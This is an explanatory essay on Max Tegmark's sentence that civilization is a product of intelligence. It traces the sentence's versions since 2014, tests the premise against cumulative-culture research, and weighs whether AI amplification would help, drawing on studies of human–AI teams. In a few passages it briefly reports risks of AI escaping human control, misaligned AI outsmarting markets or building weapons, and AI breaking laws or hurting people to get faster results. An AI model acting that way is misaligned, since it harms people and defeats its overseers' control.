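# Max Tegmark's statement that "everything we love about civilization is a product of intelligence"

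## The sentence and its versions since 2014

Max Tegmark is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who made his name in cosmology and later moved much of his research to artificial intelligence. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the institute's role more narrowly, as supporting research that advances robust and beneficial AI. The institute has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank on its page *About Artificial Intelligence*.

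Another page on the same site, the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, introduces the subject to general readers. It opens with Tegmark's sentence, quoted above his name and title: "Everything we love about civilization is a product of intelligence ..." The first clause is a premise, the second is an inference from it, and the last is a condition.

In a 2017 video interview, Massive's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, Tegmark defined intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals", and he gave the same definition on a university podcast, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*. He told Massive that no single number like an IQ can measure intelligence because it covers many separate abilities, such as multiplying, remembering, driving a car and empathy. He regards intelligence as a kind of information processing that moving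 particles carry out, which need not be biological, and he knows of no law of physics that would stop people from building machines more intelligent than themselves.

This definition doesn't require the goals to be good. A doctor planning a vaccination campaign and a general planning a massacre both use intelligence in Tegmark's sense, and more of it would help either of them. The sentence needs its last clause partly because, without it, the premise and the inference give no assurance that the extra intelligence would serve anything people love.

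### The op-ed and the open letter

The premise is older than the sentence. Its earliest traceable appearance is in *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an op-ed by Tegmark, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who works on AI, and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They were responding to the film *Transcendence*, which had just opened in American cinemas and starred Johnny Depp as a Berkeley AI professor whose mind ends up in a supercomputer. The four scientists argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. According to Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on how to keep control of AI, the Huffington Post published the op-ed on April 19.

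The four wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". They said nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI tools had "magnified" that intelligence, but assumed that everyone would want an end to war, disease and poverty. They expected the arrival of AI to be the biggest event in human history, and warned that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The op-ed already contains all the parts of Tegmark's later sentence, but its condition is grimmer. In the op-ed, failure means the end of human history, whereas the clause on FLI's page about keeping the technology beneficial leaves open how bad the alternative would be.

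The British newspaper The Independent ran the same text on May 1, with small changes of wording and with Russell ahead of Tegmark in the byline (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). The headline of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* names only the most famous of the four. The others appear above the text only as part of "a group of leading scientists", so a hurried reader could easily have attributed the whole argument to Hawking.

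An open letter repeated the premise word for word the following winter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated October 28, 2015, but that is probably the date of the web page, since the letter is at least nine months older. According to a participant's record on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015), it circulated at an FLI conference in Puerto Rico on January 3–5. On February 1, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, wrote that leaders in AI had "recently signed" it (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2015, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

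The letter differs from the op-ed in the text around the premise. In the op-ed, the premise follows the statement that the potential benefits are huge. The letter joins the two with "since", which makes the premise an explicit reason for expecting large benefits. The letter omits war from the list of evils that AI might help to end and is more cautious about the other two, calling the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". It also replaces the mention of a last event in history with a call for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

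The letter also gives its own definition of intelligence, "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences", which is closer to economists' notion of rationality than to Tegmark's broad list of skills. The two definitions differ little, because a good decision in that sense is still one that serves a given goal.

More than 11,000 people have signed the letter, including Hawking, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who disagree about how dangerous AI is. In 2017 Tegmark counted LeCun among the optimists who see little to worry about, and placed himself "more in the middle". The letter calls for more research into making AI robust and beneficial, which people could support whatever their view of the danger, and a signatory could accept the premise as an uncontroversial preamble.

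Two further versions seem to fall between the letter and Tegmark's book. In one, a short video for the World Economic Forum in March 2015 titled *Why robots must share our values*, Russell (2015) traced all that civilization offers to human intelligence, "so if we can amplify that there is no limit" to how far humanity can go. He added that people and machines must share a set of values. This is the first dated version to use the verb "amplify", and the first to draw the inference in the same sentence as the premise.

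The other is the opening line of FLI's *About Artificial Intelligence*, the page with the think-tank description. Its premise is weaker: "Most benefits of civilization stem from intelligence". The inference is put as a question about how to enhance those benefits with AI "without being replaced on the job market and perhaps altogether". The page is undated, but it looks like the predecessor of the page with Tegmark's sentence, because its reading list contains nothing clearly later than 2015, while the other page lists most of the same entries plus many newer ones. Its condition is also more specific, since it names the danger of AI replacing people, whereas "keep the technology beneficial" would cover any danger.

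### Tegmark's book and interviews

Tegmark published *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in 2017. The book's closest version of the sentence is in the third chapter, after a survey of recent AI successes in the board game Go and in machine translation. He writes that everything we love about civilization is "the product of human intelligence", and that if we can amplify it with AI, "we obviously have the potential to make life even better".

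The word "human" in the book's version limits the premise to the intelligence of people, as in the op-ed, whereas the premise on FLI's page concerns intelligence in general and "human" appears only in the inference. The book's version is also the only one with "obviously", by which Tegmark presents as self-evident a step that later debate over AI has made far from obvious. But its promise is more modest. Life could become "even better", whereas on FLI's page civilization could flourish as it never has. In support, Tegmark suggests that even modest progress in AI might bring major improvements in science and technology, and so reduce accidents, disease, injustice, war, drudgery and poverty.

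No "as long as" clause follows. Tegmark instead writes that reaping these benefits without creating new problems depends on answering many questions, and he lists four:

1. How can people make AI systems robust, so that they do what their users want without crashing, malfunctioning or falling to hackers?
2. How can legal systems become fairer and more efficient, and keep pace with digital change?
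3. How can weapons become smarter and less likely to kill civilians without setting off an uncontrollable arms race in autonomous weapons?
4. How can automation make society more prosperous without leaving people short of income or purpose?

He directs them mainly to computer scientists, legal scholars, military strategists and economists, in that order, though he wants everybody in the conversation. All four concern the near term. He discusses the possibility that AI might surpass people at everything and escape their control in later chapters, so in its original setting in the book the claim about amplification is mostly about tools that fall short of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks). On FLI's page the same claim introduces a text that also discusses superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks),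 so the word "beneficial" has to cover much more there.

In conversation, Tegmark puts the premise in the first person. On August 25, 2017, the host of a public radio program asked him about Musk's view that AI threatens the existence of civilization (Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017)). Tegmark replied that "everything I love about civilization is the product of intelligence", and that by amplifying our intelligence with AI we could solve the problems that stump us today and create a future in which humanity can "flourish like never before". He added, "Or we can screw up like never before because of poor planning". This is the most balanced version because it gives success and failure equal weight, in matching phrases.

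In the Massive video, from the same year, Tegmark uses nearly the same words but does not follow them directly with a warning. He gives the warning earlier in the interview, where he compares optimism about AI to optimism about an exam, which makes sense only for someone who studies. Just before the premise, he also credits technology with every improvement in human life since the Stone Age, a remark he also made on the radio. He does not explain how the two causes relate, but he seems to think of technology as the means by which intelligence produces the things he loves.

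A longer spoken version comes from an episode about "transhuman brains" of *Closer to Truth*, Robert Lawrence Kuhn's interview series. Mind Matters' *Physicist Max Tegmark Worries About Intelligent AI's "Suffering"* has a partial transcript. Tegmark begins by saying that AI will become either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, then credits human intelligence with everything he loves about civilization, down to "the ability to build gigantic water pumps". This time he explains that amplifying human intelligence could mean upgrading the brain or creating "pure artificial intelligence outside our bodies". He expects that building human-level intelligence from scratch will be easier than working out how the brain does it. The second option stretches the meaning of "amplifying" considerably, because an artificial mind that works on its own may add to the intelligence available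 in the world without making any person better at anything.

The episode came out on December 20, 2022, but when Kuhn recorded it is unknown, and the release date is a poor guide. Mind Matters' *If Consciousness Is Not Physical, How Can an AI Duplicate It?* shows that in May 2022 the same series released an interview with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had died in 2017, so Kuhn evidently keeps some recordings for years. Tegmark's hope that life will flourish "like never before", for billions of years, resembles the opening of his 2018 TED talk, which has that phrase but not the sentence. This is at best a faint hint of an earlier recording, because people reuse their favorite phrases for a long time. The interview is therefore not safe evidence of what Tegmark thought at the end of 2022.

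The table sets the main versions side by side.

| Who | When | Verb | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* | April 2014 | magnify | Yes, two sentences later: learn to avoid the risks |
| Future of Life Institute, open letter | January 2015 | magnify | Yes, in the next sentence: research to avoid pitfalls |
| Russell, video | March 2015 | amplify | Yes, added separately: shared values |
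| Future of Life Institute, older page | Undated | enhance | Yes, in the same sentence: people keep their place |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | amplify | Yes, as four questions to answer |
| Tegmark on Science Friday | August 2017 | amplify | Yes, as an alternative: poor planning ruins it |
| Tegmark to Massive | 2017 | amplify | Only elsewhere in the interview |
| Tegmark on Future of Life Institute's current page | By February 2018 | amplify | Yes, in the same sentence: keep the technology beneficial |
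| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | none ("gaining access to") | Yes, in the next sentence: make sure it is not the last event |
| Tegmark on *Closer to Truth* | Released December 2022 | amplify | Only as a contrast: best or worst thing ever |

### Who wrote the premise

FLI credits the full sentence to Tegmark, and there is no good reason to doubt the credit. "Everything we love" and "flourish like never before" match how he wrote and talked in 2017, and neither phrase occurs in the op-ed, the open letter or Russell's versions. The premise is harder to attribute to one person because it first appeared under four people's names.

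Russell is the most likely source. In *Human Compatible*, he recalls a talk he gave to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London in November 2013. He told them that success in creating superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He also asked them to imagine how humanity would react if an alien civilization announced that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. Both ideas are in the op-ed published five months later. The line about the biggest event comes immediately after the sentence containing the premise, so at least part of that paragraph began with Russell.

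Russell has also kept using the premise without co-authors. It appears in his 2015 video and, in almost the same words, opens the second paragraph of the preface to his book: "Everything civilization has to offer is the product of our intelligence". A slide in his *AI: The Story So Far* has the shorter form "Everything we have is the product of intelligence". *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, another set of his slides, gives the wish "to magnify those benefits that flow from" human intelligence as one reason for doing AI. The op-ed also uses the verb "magnify". Tegmark's earliest dated use on his own is from 2017, two years after Russell's, and by then Russell had already used the wording "so if we can amplify".

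This is not proof. Neither set of slides has a date, and the second quotes an article from 2014, so Russell may have made it after the op-ed. Any of the four could have reused the line from their joint text, as Hawking did in a 2016 speech. When Russell explains what the op-ed took from his Dulwich talk, he mentions only the sentence about the biggest event, not the premise. The op-ed's remark that no physical law prevents particles from performing more advanced computations than those in human brains is very close to what Tegmark says in his own interviews. The open letter does not settle the matter either, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) credits it especially to the institute's founders and Russell, which again includes both candidates. Without a use of the premise from before April 2014, or a recollection from one of the four, the question stays open.

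### When it reached FLI's page, and where it went

FLI's page with the sentence has no date. Its text refers to the Puerto Rico conference, so it cannot be older than January 2015. The earliest dated copy of the exact sentence is a blog's repost from February 2018, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so FLI put the sentence at the head of the page between those dates. The page's current reading list includes a TED talk Tegmark gave in April 2018, so FLI has revised the page at least once since adding the sentence.

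The sentence may therefore have come before or after *Life 3.0*. Tegmark may have condensed the book's passage for the web page, or expanded an existing motto when he wrote the book. The sentence resembles his radio answer of August 2017, which is consistent with a date around then but also with an earlier one.

The rest of the page clearly draws on the op-ed. Its warning about misaligned AI lists the same dangers, from outsmarting financial markets to developing weapons that people cannot understand. In both texts, superintelligence might help eradicate war, disease and poverty, and might be the biggest event in human history and the last. But the page's solution is to align the AI's goals with ours in time, a more technical task than the op-ed's general advice to avoid the risks. FLI also states its policy toward AI on this page, so Tegmark's sentence is in effect a motto for FLI's position.

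Much of the sentence's spread seems to have come from people copying the page. Pressenza, an international news agency, reprinted a long stretch of it, from the sentence down to the statement of policy, with a link to an older address on FLI's site. Its version lacks the long section on myths about AI that the page has now. The sentence may have been on the page before that section was added, or an editor may have cut the section from the reprint. IDnext's *Artificial intelligence* is another reprint with the same opening, and FLI links to versions in Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

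Pressenza, IDnext and the 2018 blog all keep both Tegmark's name and the condition. That is not very surprising, even for a quotation this widely copied, because the full sentence is at the top of the page with his name directly beneath it. Someone who copies the page from the beginning therefore includes both.

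## Whether civilization is a product of intelligence

The premise can mean that intelligence was necessary for everything we love about civilization, that it was the main cause, or that it was the only cause.

The wording on FLI's page best fits the main-cause reading. Calling something "a product of" intelligence leaves room for other causes, just as bread is a product of flour but also of water and heat. The phrase still suggests that intelligence was a major cause, because nobody would call bread a product of a minor ingredient like salt. In his book and on the radio, Tegmark used "the product", which comes closer to making intelligence the only cause.

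Even if intelligence was necessary for civilization, it doesn't follow that adding more through AI would help civilization flourish. Intelligence must still be scarce enough for more of it to make a difference. Oxygen was necessary too, but extra oxygen wouldn't improve civilization. Tegmark's inference becomes plausible if intelligence was the main cause, even if it wasn't the only one, since more of what mattered most in the past may well help again, and he claims only a "potential" for this.

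### The case for the premise

Hawking, one of the op-ed's four authors, later gave examples in a speech in Cambridge in October 2016, at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. The transcript, Hawking's *LCFI Launch* (2016), credits human intelligence with everything "our civilisation has achieved", and lists mastering fire, growing food and understanding the cosmos. The op-ed's wording was everything civilization "has to offer". "Achieved" is easier to defend, because an achievement usually involves somebody pursuing a goal.

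The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful version of the claim years earlier, when the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. His answer, *Superintelligence* (2009), attributes humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" and not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He also considers our brains responsible for our complex social organization and for the technical, economic and scientific advances that "undergird modern civilization", but he adds the qualification "for better and worse", which Tegmark's premise lacks.

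Bostrom also called human brain power "arguably" the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. The inference depends on this claim because the claim is about what holds civilization back, not just what built it. His essay was short and offered no measurement to support it.

The best evidence for the premise is the comparison between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees have hands and live in groups, but they have never built a telescope or a hospital. It is therefore hard to deny that civilization required human intelligence, which is a good candidate for the main difference between them and us. But people who lived shortly before the invention of farming had brains much like ours and no cities, writing or vaccines. Inborn brain power can't explain that difference, so something else must have changed.

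### Knowledge that nobody worked out

Many researchers think the change was in the stock of knowledge people inherited. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, argues that our species owes its success less to clever individuals than to cumulative culture. People copy what earlier generations did, make small changes, by accident or on purpose, and keep those that seem to work. Over many generations, this can produce techniques no one person could have invented in a lifetime.

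Henrich's *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) makes the same case with the story of an American expedition that set out across Panama in 1854. Lieutenant Isaac Strain and his men, 27 in all, were experienced frontiersmen, but they ignored the advice of the indigenous Cuna. They couldn't catch fish after their fishhook broke, and they failed to make the spears and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a toad. Six died before a British survey team, traveling with Cuna guides in Cuna canoes, rescued the rest.

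The story shows that intelligence, even in a cooperative and highly motivated group, is a poor substitute for inherited know-how. It doesn't show how the Cuna acquired their know-how, much of which their ancestors may have worked out by reasoning over the centuries.

Henrich's example of maize is more telling. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to corn meal. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin that the body otherwise can't get from the corn. This prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. When researchers asked why they added ash, people said that it was their "custom" and wasn't necessary. Whoever first added ash could conceivably have noticed a benefit, but the practice survived among people who didn't know of one.

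Understanding can also come after an invention. Henrich points out that people learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines, then used that knowledge to build better ones. He also argues that the growing body of culture drove the rapid expansion of the human brain over the last two million years, because people needed bigger brains to learn and store it. If he is right, intelligence is partly a product of culture, as well as the other way around.

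Of Hawking's three examples, understanding the cosmos is a clear success of reasoning, although each physicist starts from what others have found. The other two, using fire and farming, are much older, and nobody recorded how people learned them. Copying and gradual improvement could have produced both skills with little insight at any one step.

### The wheel experiment

Historical cases can't settle how much the inventors understood, so researchers in Lille, France, tried to observe the process in a laboratory. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) describe the method, which they reused in Gothenburg, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. A four-spoked wheel rolls down a one-meter sloping track. Each spoke carries a weight with 12 possible positions, and participants look for the arrangement that makes the wheel roll fastest. They work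 in chains of five people, who represent five generations. Each person has five tries and passes the last two arrangements and their results to the next person. Afterward, to test whether they understand the physics, participants judge which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

In the basic version of the Lille experiment, with 14 chains, the wheel's average speed on each person's last try rose from about 124 meters per hour in the first generation to about 146 in the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. But people understood the wheel no better than before, and their average test score stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. People in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster.

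The replication complicates this result. Högberg and colleagues tested 90 people, nearly all of them students, in 18 chains. Speed rose again, by about 0.9 meters per hour with each try. But the theories that participants wrote for their successors also improved, by about 0.4 points per generation through the fourth, on a scale from 0 to 4. Better theories were correlated with faster wheels, while scores on the ten pairs were related to neither. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because people had practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing them. They also think the experiment can't separate social learning from reasoning. But the correlation doesn't prove that better understanding made the wheels faster, because theories and speed could both have improved as later participants inherited more.

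The anthropologist Olivier Morin made a simpler objection to the Lille study in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. He argued that imperfect understanding is still some understanding, and that "learners do not tinker at random". The students mostly avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. The Lille researchers accept that intelligence plays some role, though one of them, Robert Boyd, still thinks the evidence favors culture. Derex and Boyd's *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015) had earlier found a role for both. Reasoning mattered for innovation in a computer task, but groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

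Whether larger groups do better is less certain. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study in which chains of people learned complex tasks such as knot tying. Chains where each newcomer could learn from five people made much more progress than chains where each had a single teacher. History News Network, reporting on this line of research, quotes Henrich as saying that for producing fancy tools "it's better to be social than smart". But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper planes flew farther over the generations only when each participant learned from one predecessor. With two or four predecessors there was no improvement, perhaps because people had too many designs to keep in mind. The effect of group size seems to depend on the task and on how much each learner can take in.

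Copying also has limits, which support the premise. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses another of Henrich's examples, in which people prepare manioc, a root crop, without knowing what several of the steps are for. Copying the steps works as long as nothing changes. When the usual materials run out or people need to use an old tool for a new job, they will often need to know why the technique worked. Modern societies change quickly, so reasoning may matter more to them than it did to the societies Henrich describes.

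### Cooperation, institutions and energy

Civilization has other causes besides intelligence and inherited knowledge. People enjoy safe streets and sound money largely because strangers keep rules and promises, which intelligence doesn't guarantee. People also didn't simply think up the institutions that sustain this cooperation. Henrich, in *Our Collective Brain*, calls humans "terrible at designing effective institutions" and recommends letting institutions compete so that societies can keep the ones that work. Setting up such a competition would take some intelligence, though.

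Energy is a third rival explanation. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, describes how wages in England before the eighteenth century rose when plague killed many people and fell when the population recovered, because human labor limited what the country could produce. Coal-burning machines removed that limit. At first the surplus mostly fed a larger population, and later it raised living standards as well. The English had far more energy at their disposal in 1850 than in 1600, though their brains were no better.

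It is still safe to say that civilization required intelligence. Coal had been underground for millions of years before anyone built an engine to burn it. But intelligence was not the only cause, and when every cause depends on the others, it is often meaningless to ask which contributed most, just as nobody can say whether the length or the width of a field contributes more to its area. Whether intelligence was the main cause depends on what one compares and how broadly one defines the word.

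### Whether groups can be intelligent

Defenders of the premise can reply that culture and institutions are intelligence at work in groups. Bostrom took this view in 2009, counting creativity, social intuition and wisdom as intelligence and treating scientific journals, peer review, the patent system and even the norm against personal attacks in scientific debate as ways to improve "our collective intelligence". Agüera y Arcas goes further and calls humanity "already collectively superintelligent", although individuals are only "smart-ish" and a random city dweller probably couldn't explain a flush toilet. Tegmark's definition allows this reply, since cities and scientific communities, like people, can accomplish complex goals. On this view, the maize recipe is a product of intelligence even if no cook ever understood it.

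The reply supports the premise but weakens the inference. If "intelligence" includes every way in which people jointly get things done, the premise becomes almost true by definition. An AI system may add reasoning, memory and planning, but it doesn't thereby add trust between strangers or honest judges. The argument would therefore have a gap if it used "intelligence" in this broad sense in the premise and in a narrower sense in the inference.

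Agüera y Arcas describes AI models trained on large amounts of human text as "compressed distillations" of our collective intelligence. Such a model can contain know-how that no one person has, including recipes whose purpose nobody remembers. One could have helped Strain's men if somebody had written down what the Cuna knew. But a detailed description of an honest court doesn't make any court more honest, because some of what makes groups effective isn't information.

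Bostrom's claim about the rate-limiting factor therefore supports the inference better than the premise does. It can be true even if much past progress came from coal, trust and luck. It may also be true in some areas and false in others. For example, a shortage of ideas may hold back the treatment of a rare disease, while a shortage of honest officials holds back road building.

### The history of the word

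In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Stephen Cave (2020) quotes the 2014 op-ed's version of the statement and calls it false unless "intelligence" covers all human talents. He notes that eighteenth-century writers prized industriousness and frugality, and that even Francis Galton, who founded eugenics and tried to show that mental ability is hereditary, thought achievement also took zeal and hard work. Cave adds that intelligence tests aren't meant to measure altruism, leadership or wisdom.

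This part of his argument does bear on whether the premise is true, but what people believed in the eighteenth century is weak evidence of what built civilization. His point about the definition is stronger. Tegmark can answer it, since he counts even empathy as intelligence, but then he has to accept the broad meaning and the gap that comes with it.

Most of Cave's paper is about the history of "intelligence" as a term for ranking people. Aristotle held that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature, and European colonizers later used supposed differences in mental ability to justify conquest. The word was uncommon in English until the late nineteenth century, when it spread along with eugenics. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists turned it into a tool for ranking and tested 1.75 million army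 recruits during the First World War. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to place "the Nordic race group" at the top, but later admitted that this analysis was baseless.

This history doesn't make the premise false, because how people once used the word "intelligence" has no bearing on what caused civilization. Cave takes no position on the science of intelligence and doesn't want to abandon the term. But the history does help explain the premise's appeal. Cave observes that the people who praise intelligence most loudly in debates about AI have largely belonged to the group that such rankings favored, which may be why so few of them thought the claim needed an argument. The history is also a reason not to confuse "civilization is a product of intelligence" with "civilization is a product of the most intelligent people". Tegmark's sentence doesn't make the second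 claim, and the research on cumulative culture is evidence against it, since so much useful knowledge came from people who merely copied their neighbors and made small changes.

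## Whether amplifying intelligence would make civilization flourish

Suppose the premise is true, at least in the sense that intelligence did more than inherited know-how, cooperation or coal to create what we love about civilization. Tegmark's inference then has four steps:

1. Intelligence produced everything we love about civilization.
2. AI can amplify human intelligence.
3. More of a cause tends to produce more of its effects.
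4. AI could therefore produce much more of what we love.

Tegmark never states step 3, but the argument depends on it. The step could be false because intelligence also has effects that nobody loves, or because adding more intelligence eventually makes little difference.

### The mirror argument

Nuclear weapons, nerve gas and computer viruses are also products of intelligence. Replacing "love" with "hate" in steps 1 and 4 gives an argument of the same form: intelligence produced everything we hate about civilization, so AI could produce much more of it. "Everything" is an exaggeration here, because cruelty takes little intelligence, but it is also an exaggeration in the original argument.

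The literary scholar Alan Jacobs made much the same objection in the margins of *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that starts from Tegmark's premise. Beside a long list of what intelligence has given us, Jacobs wrote that anything looks good if you count only its successes.

The two arguments don't contradict each other, since each concludes only that something could happen. Together they give a reason to expect amplification to have a large effect, but not necessarily a good one. Tegmark's definition of intelligence covers goals of any kind, so amplifying intelligence gives people more of whatever they want, and the result depends on what they want.

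A defender can argue that most people would rather live now than in 1700, so people have apparently used intelligence well on balance. Suppose intelligence has produced three units of good for every two of harm. If AI multiplies both by ten, the net gain grows from one unit to ten. This argument works as long as later benefits can make up for the harms, but they couldn't make up for a nuclear war that killed everyone. History is also weak evidence about the risk of such a catastrophe, because if one had happened, nobody would be alive to study it.

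The effect of more intelligence also depends on why people do harm. Andreessen expects AI to reduce deaths in war, because leaders make terrible decisions under pressure with too little information, and AI advisers would help them make better ones. Jacobs replied that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people. Both are right about some wars, so more intelligence should reduce the harm that comes from error and increase the harm that people intend.

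### Diminishing returns

Even if everyone had good goals, extra intelligence might add little. A ten-year project to develop a drug might involve four years of thinking and six of trials. If AI made the thinking ten times faster, the project would take 6.4 years, and even instant thinking would only cut it to six, because the trials would take as long as before.

If thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes 6 + 4/*s* years. Doubling the speed of thought saves two years, doubling it again saves one, and a third doubling saves six months. Going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast saves less than five months. However fast the researchers think, the project can't go more than about 1.7 times as fast as it did at first unless something also shortens the trials.

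Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed this problem in 2024. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. He listed five things that can limit progress when intelligence is plentiful:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a brilliant experimenter.
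- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behavior of governments.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

Amodei is still very optimistic about biology. He guesses that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. That tenfold speedup is far more than the drug project allows. Part of the difference comes from working in parallel. A hundred teams running six-year trials at the same time would finish a hundred drugs in six years. But each trial would still take six years, which is why he is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into a single year.

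Intelligence might also shorten the trials. Amodei says trials take so long largely because many drugs barely work, and researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Drugs with large effects get through faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If better drugs cut the trials in the example from six years to two, thinking ten times faster would bring the whole project down to 2.4 years.

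His evidence that a shortage of intelligence holds back biology is mixed. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that ideas were scarcer than equipment. He also points out that the same few researchers often make several of the big discoveries. Skill may not be the whole explanation, though, because early success brings money, students and better laboratories.

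Amodei's forecast assumes that the AI is aligned and would not break laws or hurt people to get results faster. His later essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the same definition of powerful AI. He therefore accepts both Tegmark's argument that amplifying intelligence could help civilization flourish and the opposing argument that the same AI could endanger it.

### Amplification and replacement

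Tegmark's sentence is about amplifying *human* intelligence, so that people get better at reaching their own goals. AI can also replace people by doing their work or making their decisions, a worry that the Future of Life Institute raised in the opening line of its older page.

The same tool can amplify some people and replace others. Jason Furman, an economist who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did in his time (Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*). AI would amplify those ten and replace the other 25. He treats whether it should do so as a separate and more important question. Andreessen is more optimistic. In a later interview, according to his firm a16z, he described AI less as a replacement technology than as "cognitive augmentation" that gives individuals capabilities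 that used to require teams of experts, though those experts might see it as replacement.

Experiments can show whether people perform better with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds, reads and combines new studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The researchers express the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means that people with AI did better.

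| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So AI helps people on average, but people and AI together do worse than whichever is better alone. The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the effect sizes, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI alone.

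The 2024 analysis suggests a reason. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 81% accurate on the birds alone and 90% with the AI's help. On the reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

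People and AI may have better ways of working together. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation, and other features of those experiments could explain it. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because doctors and AI made different mistakes. But the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports disappointing results when the researcher Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

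These experiments support Tegmark's inference, which requires only that people do better with AI than without it. But they also suggest that amplification may not last. When AI is better than a person at a task, an employer who cares only about the result has a reason to remove the person, and such tasks become more common as AI improves. The newer analysis may understate this. It includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used older models.

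Replacement could still make people richer. Andreessen argues that technology raises wages by making each worker more productive, but this holds only while employers need workers. He argues separately that if machines did all the work, prices would fall almost to zero and everyone could afford nearly everything. That might count as flourishing, but human intelligence would contribute little to it.

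### Mathematics and the economy in 2026

Extra intelligence ought to help mathematics most, because a proof is nearly all thinking and doesn't need a six-year trial. In May 2026 an AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Ten more advances in mathematics and computer science followed in August, and in September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems. If flourishing means finding out more, mathematics flourished more in 2026 than ever before.

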